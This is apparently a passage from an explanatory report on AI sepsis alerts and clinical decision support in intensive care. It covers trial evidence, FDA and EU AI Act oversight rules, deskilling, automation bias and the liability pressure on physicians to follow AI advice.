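Researchers at the University of Michigan examined how the sepsis model's accuracy depended on when it made its predictions. Over the whole hospital stay, the model picked out high-risk patients 87% of the time, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. This fell to 63% when the researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Guessing would score 50% on this measure.

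A physician who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, checks lactate and starts antibiotics, and the patient's record shows each of these steps. A model can use these entries to predict sepsis accurately without giving her any new information. If its alert appears on her screen, it may look like independent confirmation, much like the diagnoses that the language model copied from physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial.

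Staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The commentary attributes this to alert fatigue, workload and the model's errors. If most alerts are false or late, ignoring many of them is sensible, but staff who stop reading them will also miss the few that could have helped.

### What US regulators accepted in 2026

Many sepsis tools have operated without review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). In April 2026, the FDA cleared the first AI system that monitors patients continuously for sepsis. Bayesian Health makes the system, which Medical Device Network describes as part of the TREWS platform.

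Medical Device Network also attributes the clearance to the 2022 mortality study, but the summary published by FDA (2026) relies on a different study, which tested the accuracy of the flags rather than patient survival. It covered 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. A computer screened out the patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and physicians then judged the remaining records without seeing the computer's result. For the first two measures below, the target was a confidence interval entirely above 80%.

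| Measure | Result (95% confidence interval) | Target met |
|---|---|---|
| **Encounters with sepsis that received a flag in time** | 79.4% (74.2 to 84.6) | No |
| **Encounters without sepsis that received no flag** | 89.5% (88.8 to 90.2) | Yes |
| **Flags that were correct** | 11.7% (10.0 to 13.2) | No target |

The FDA cleared the device on its overall performance despite the missed target. The low share of correct flags is less damning than it looks, because only about 3% of the encounters involved sepsis. If a share $\pi$ of patients have sepsis, the probability that a flagged patient has it is

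$$\frac{\text{sens}\times\pi}{\text{sens}\times\pi+(1-\text{spec})(1-\pi)}$$

Here sens is the share of sepsis patients who receive a flag, and spec is the share of other patients who do not. With the figures in the table and $\pi$ at 3%, about 19% of flagged patients have sepsis. This is higher than 11.7% because one patient can set off several flags, some of them at the wrong time. In a unit where 20% of patients had sepsis, about 65% of flagged patients would have it, if the device's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. A physician who works in both places should trust the same flag much more in the unit where sepsis is more common.

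The study does not answer the Michigan researchers' question. The device's 115 inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist consultations, all of which can reflect a physician's suspicion of sepsis. A flag could also appear up to 24 hours after sepsis began and still count as timely. The summary gives no separate accuracy figure for flags that appeared before anyone suspected sepsis, the ones most likely to change a physician's mind. It also says that no one should use a flag as the "sole basis" for deciding whether a patient has sepsis.

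### Alerts in randomised trials

Researchers can avoid the problem with the TREWS comparison by randomly assigning who gets the alert. They have done this with alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that affects more than half of intensive care patients. These alerts use a simple rule instead of AI, appearing when a blood test shows that creatinine, a waste product the kidneys normally remove, has risen by a certain amount.

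*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, itself a randomised trial, summarises the earlier research. Seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better patient outcomes, but the three randomised trials were less favourable. One from 2015 found more dialysis among surgical patients in the alert group, and one from 2021 found higher death rates with alerts at non-teaching hospitals. The 2021 result comes from a subgroup of the trial's hospitals and could be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that the alerts caused the extra deaths. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that an alert is harmless just because a physician can ignore it.

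A correct alert can do harm if it leads to the wrong treatment. Rising creatinine may mean that a patient needs more fluid, or that the kidneys are congested and the patient needs less, and the alert doesn't distinguish between the two. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with more specialist consultations, more dialysis and less worsening of the kidney injury, but not with lower mortality.

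A trial in Thailand randomly assigned groups of emergency patients to a machine-learning sepsis alert or usual care. About 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% with usual care, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*. This is better evidence than the TREWS study that an alert can speed up treatment, though faster treatment does not by itself show that more patients survive.

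Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI and five tested other computerised support. Eight improved at least one measure of care, such as how closely staff followed a protocol or how early they recognised deterioration. Two reported lower mortality, one with a sepsis prediction model and one with a machine-learning early-warning system. Both systems predict that a patient will get worse, so neither trial supports letting a program choose the treatment. The trial reports often omitted details of how clinicians had interacted with the system. Without a record of whether physicians followed the advice, adapted it or never saw it, it is hard to tell why a trial found no benefit.

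### Treatment advice and language models in intensive care

No trial has yet reported whether a language model's advice helps intensive care patients. The most ambitious attempt is a planned American trial of 1,000 patients, registered as NCT07293078 and described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*. When a patient arrives in intensive care, researchers will send the anonymised admission record to ChatGPT-5, which will return a main diagnosis, up to five ranked possibilities, suggestions for further information and a prioritised list of treatments. Physicians will see this advice for half of the patients, chosen at random, and the researchers will hide it from them for the other half.

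As in Cusacovich and colleagues' simulated consultations, the researchers will use the hidden advice to measure how often physicians make the model's mistakes on their own. The main outcome is medical errors during the first seven days, as judged by reviewers who don't know which patients had AI support. Physicians will also report whether the advice changed their diagnosis or treatment.

Physicians in the trial may treat patients in both groups and apply what they learn from the advice in one group to the other, which would hide some of the effect. Survival after 90 days is a secondary outcome, and 1,000 patients are too few to measure it well. Assuming a quarter of patients normally die, the trial would probably detect an improvement only if the advice prevented about seven or eight deaths per 100 patients, which hardly any intensive care treatment achieves. The model also gives advice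 only at admission, so the physician of the man with pneumonia would get no new advice on the third day, when she has to decide about diuretics. The registry still listed the trial as not yet enrolling at the end of May 2026, and the first interim analysis comes after 12 months, so results are unlikely before mid-2027.

In a smaller trial, 15 participants in a medical intensive care unit worked with and without generative AI in turn. It was due to finish in May 2026, according to Tundra Space's *Evaluation of the Feasibility and Effectiveness of Generative AI-Assisted Multidisciplinary Decision Support*, and no results appear to have been published. Its questionnaires cover usability, workload and confidence, so it won't show whether treatment improved.

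Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere are at an earlier stage with AVA, an AI system that advises on patients with sepsis who need a ventilator because of severe lung failure. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Clinician Turing Test" in which 350 critical care clinicians will read nine written cases, each with a treatment plan from either AVA or the patient's real clinicians. If participants can't tell which is which, the researchers will take this as a sign that AVA's advice is safe and appropriate enough for further testing. They expected results in 2026, but none appear to have been published, and the study was still enrolling clinicians by invitation in April (Tundra Space, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support for Sepsis and ARDS*).

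Passing the test would rule out bizarre advice, which is worth doing before anyone uses the program on patients, but it would not show that the advice is good. A program that reproduced physicians' habits perfectly, including giving too much fluid, would pass. The program might also fail because it treated patients better than physicians do, since clinicians would notice that its plans looked unusual. The researchers will also ask participants how safe and appropriate each plan seems, and those answers may be more useful than the guesses about who wrote it.

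The results for KINBIOTICS, a German program that recommends antibiotics for sepsis, come from interviews. In Düvel (2025), *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*, 19 intensive care physicians judged a pilot version's advice on five example patients. The interviewers told them the advice was probably not yet reliable. The physicians agreed with 56 of 90 recommendations for the first antibiotic and 41 of 90 for the follow-up two or three days later, when laboratory results were available.

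The program often recommended piperacillin/tazobactam, a broad-spectrum combination, because it was by far the most common treatment in the training data. One physician called it "an absolute no-go" for a patient with *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood. Younger physicians tended to agree with the program, while more experienced ones were more confident in accepting or rejecting its advice. This is worrying because if a program reproduced poor prescribing from old records, the physicians least able to recognise it would be the ones most inclined to follow it. But the study can only suggest that this might happen, because it had 19 volunteers and treated no patients.

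The best evidence on how language-model support affects patients comes from primary care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 trial in Kenya, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the other group. After adjustment, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the interval included 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers found no sign of harm. Patients in intensive care are far sicker, so both good and bad advice could affect them more.

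### Skill after long use

A program that improves physicians' decisions today could still leave them less able to manage without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced specialists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In examinations performed without AI, the specialists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

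A loss of skill would explain the fall, but so would a change in the patients who had examinations without AI, or a heavier workload. The study was observational, so it can't rule these out. Spotting a polyp on a moving image is also quite different from choosing a dose of fluid. The closest parallel in intensive care is probably the sepsis alert, because a physician who expects a warning may look less carefully for early signs. The physicians in the simulated ward and the written sepsis cases used the AI for an hour or two at most, so those experiments can't show whether this happens. A hospital with a safe backup for patients could test this by switching an alert off for randomly chosen weeks and comparing how soon staff recognised sepsis with how soon they did before it was installed.

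### FDA guidance on urgent decisions

Some decision support software in the United States does not count as a medical device, so its makers need no FDA clearance. Congress set four conditions for this in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The first, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) summarises it, is that the software must not analyse medical images or signals. The software must also work with medical information about the patient and support a health professional's decision. The fourth is that the professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

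The 2026 guidance replaced the 2022 version, which treated urgent decisions as a reason to fail the third condition. The FDA moved its discussion of urgency and automation bias to the fourth, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. This is more logical, since the danger is that a hurried physician will accept advice without checking it. Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. The National Law Review concludes that the FDA removed most of the language that automatically excluded urgent decisions but left one passage in, perhaps by oversight. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* advises that software for urgent decisions is still a regulated device.

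A program that proposed fluid and norepinephrine for the man with pneumonia while his blood pressure was 58 would therefore have a weak case for exemption. It might have a stronger case on the third day, when his physician has hours to decide about diuretics. If the program also analyzed the waveform from his arterial line, it would probably fail the first condition regardless of how much time the physician had.

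The guidance also affects how many options a program shows. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The National Law Review points out that the agency doesn't explain how it will judge whether only one is appropriate. In sepsis, several plans are often reasonable, so a developer who wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason to list them all. However, a list did not help physicians in the six difficult cases.

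The fourth condition has a similar weakness, because it depends on physicians being able to judge a recommendation when they can see its basis. In the experiments on explanations, physicians often followed wrong advice even after seeing the basis for it.

### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that this person be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

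Awareness of the risk of overreliance protects physicians only modestly, since flawed advice misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI. The right to override also does little to help a physician who can't tell which recommendation to override. A developer could better meet the aim of Article 14 by showing how the program has performed on similar patients, or by marking a recommendation that relies on six-hour-old blood results.

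### When disagreeing with AI becomes a legal risk

A physician may know that a program is fallible and still follow it because she fears a lawsuit. Bettelheim (2026) reported on experiments with mock jurors in the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the main experiment, which had more than 1,300 participants, in June 2025, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

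The jurors considered two invented lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist missed bleeding in the brain, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. When an AI had detected the abnormality, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the bleeding case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Both percentages were lower when the AI had missed it too. Jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they learned how often the AI made mistakes.

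This could change how a physician responds to advice even if it doesn't change her opinion of the advice. Suppose she must choose between her plan and the program's, and exactly one of them is right. The advice is right with probability $p$. A wrong choice costs $H$ in harm to the patient, plus a legal cost to her of $L_F$ if she followed wrong advice or $L_R$ if she rejected right advice. Following the program has the lower expected cost if

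$$p>\frac{H+L_F}{2H+L_F+L_R}$$

If the two legal costs are equal, the threshold is 50%, and she should choose whichever plan is more likely to be right. If $H$ is 100, $L_F$ is 20 and $L_R$ is 80, the threshold falls to 40%. She would then follow advice she thought had a 45% chance of being right, even though she gave her own plan a 55% chance. A questionnaire on trust would not detect this, because her trust in the program could be perfectly calibrated.

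The mock trials provide evidence about $L_R$ but not about $L_F$, because none included a radiologist who followed the AI to a positive finding that was wrong. Jurors might be just as harsh on a physician who gave a dangerous dose because a program recommended it. The mock jurors also read a short description instead of hearing expert witnesses for days, as a court might. And a radiologist can easily agree with an AI that flags a possible cancer by ordering another scan, which costs money and causes worry but seldom does serious harm. Bernstein is concerned about this kind of defensive medicine. In sepsis, agreeing with the program can be more dangerous, because it may mean giving half a litre of fluid to a man whose lungs are already full.

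Physicians can feel this pressure without knowing about the mock trials. The German physicians who tried KINBIOTICS thought having to document and justify each departure from its advice would be a burden. If a hospital requires a written reason only when a physician rejects the advice, following it becomes easier and probably feels safer.

The American Medical Association wants laws that protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and wants developers to disclose performance data and carry adequate insurance. Disclosure would help because jurors were more lenient when they knew the error rate, and physicians need similar figures to decide when to overrule a program. Broad liability protection is harder to judge because its effect depends on whom it covers. It could free physicians to reject advice, but if it protected only those who had followed the program, it would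 lower $L_F$ and make overreliance more attractive.

The way a physician works may also affect her legal risk. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up by Bernstein's team in which nearly 75% of mock jurors thought a radiologist who had reviewed a scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The mistake and the harm were the same in both cases. For the man with pneumonia, a second review might mean that his physician records a plan, reads the program's advice and then examines him again. She would need time for this, but it would give her a chance to check whether she should refuse the half litre, and a better defence if she did.
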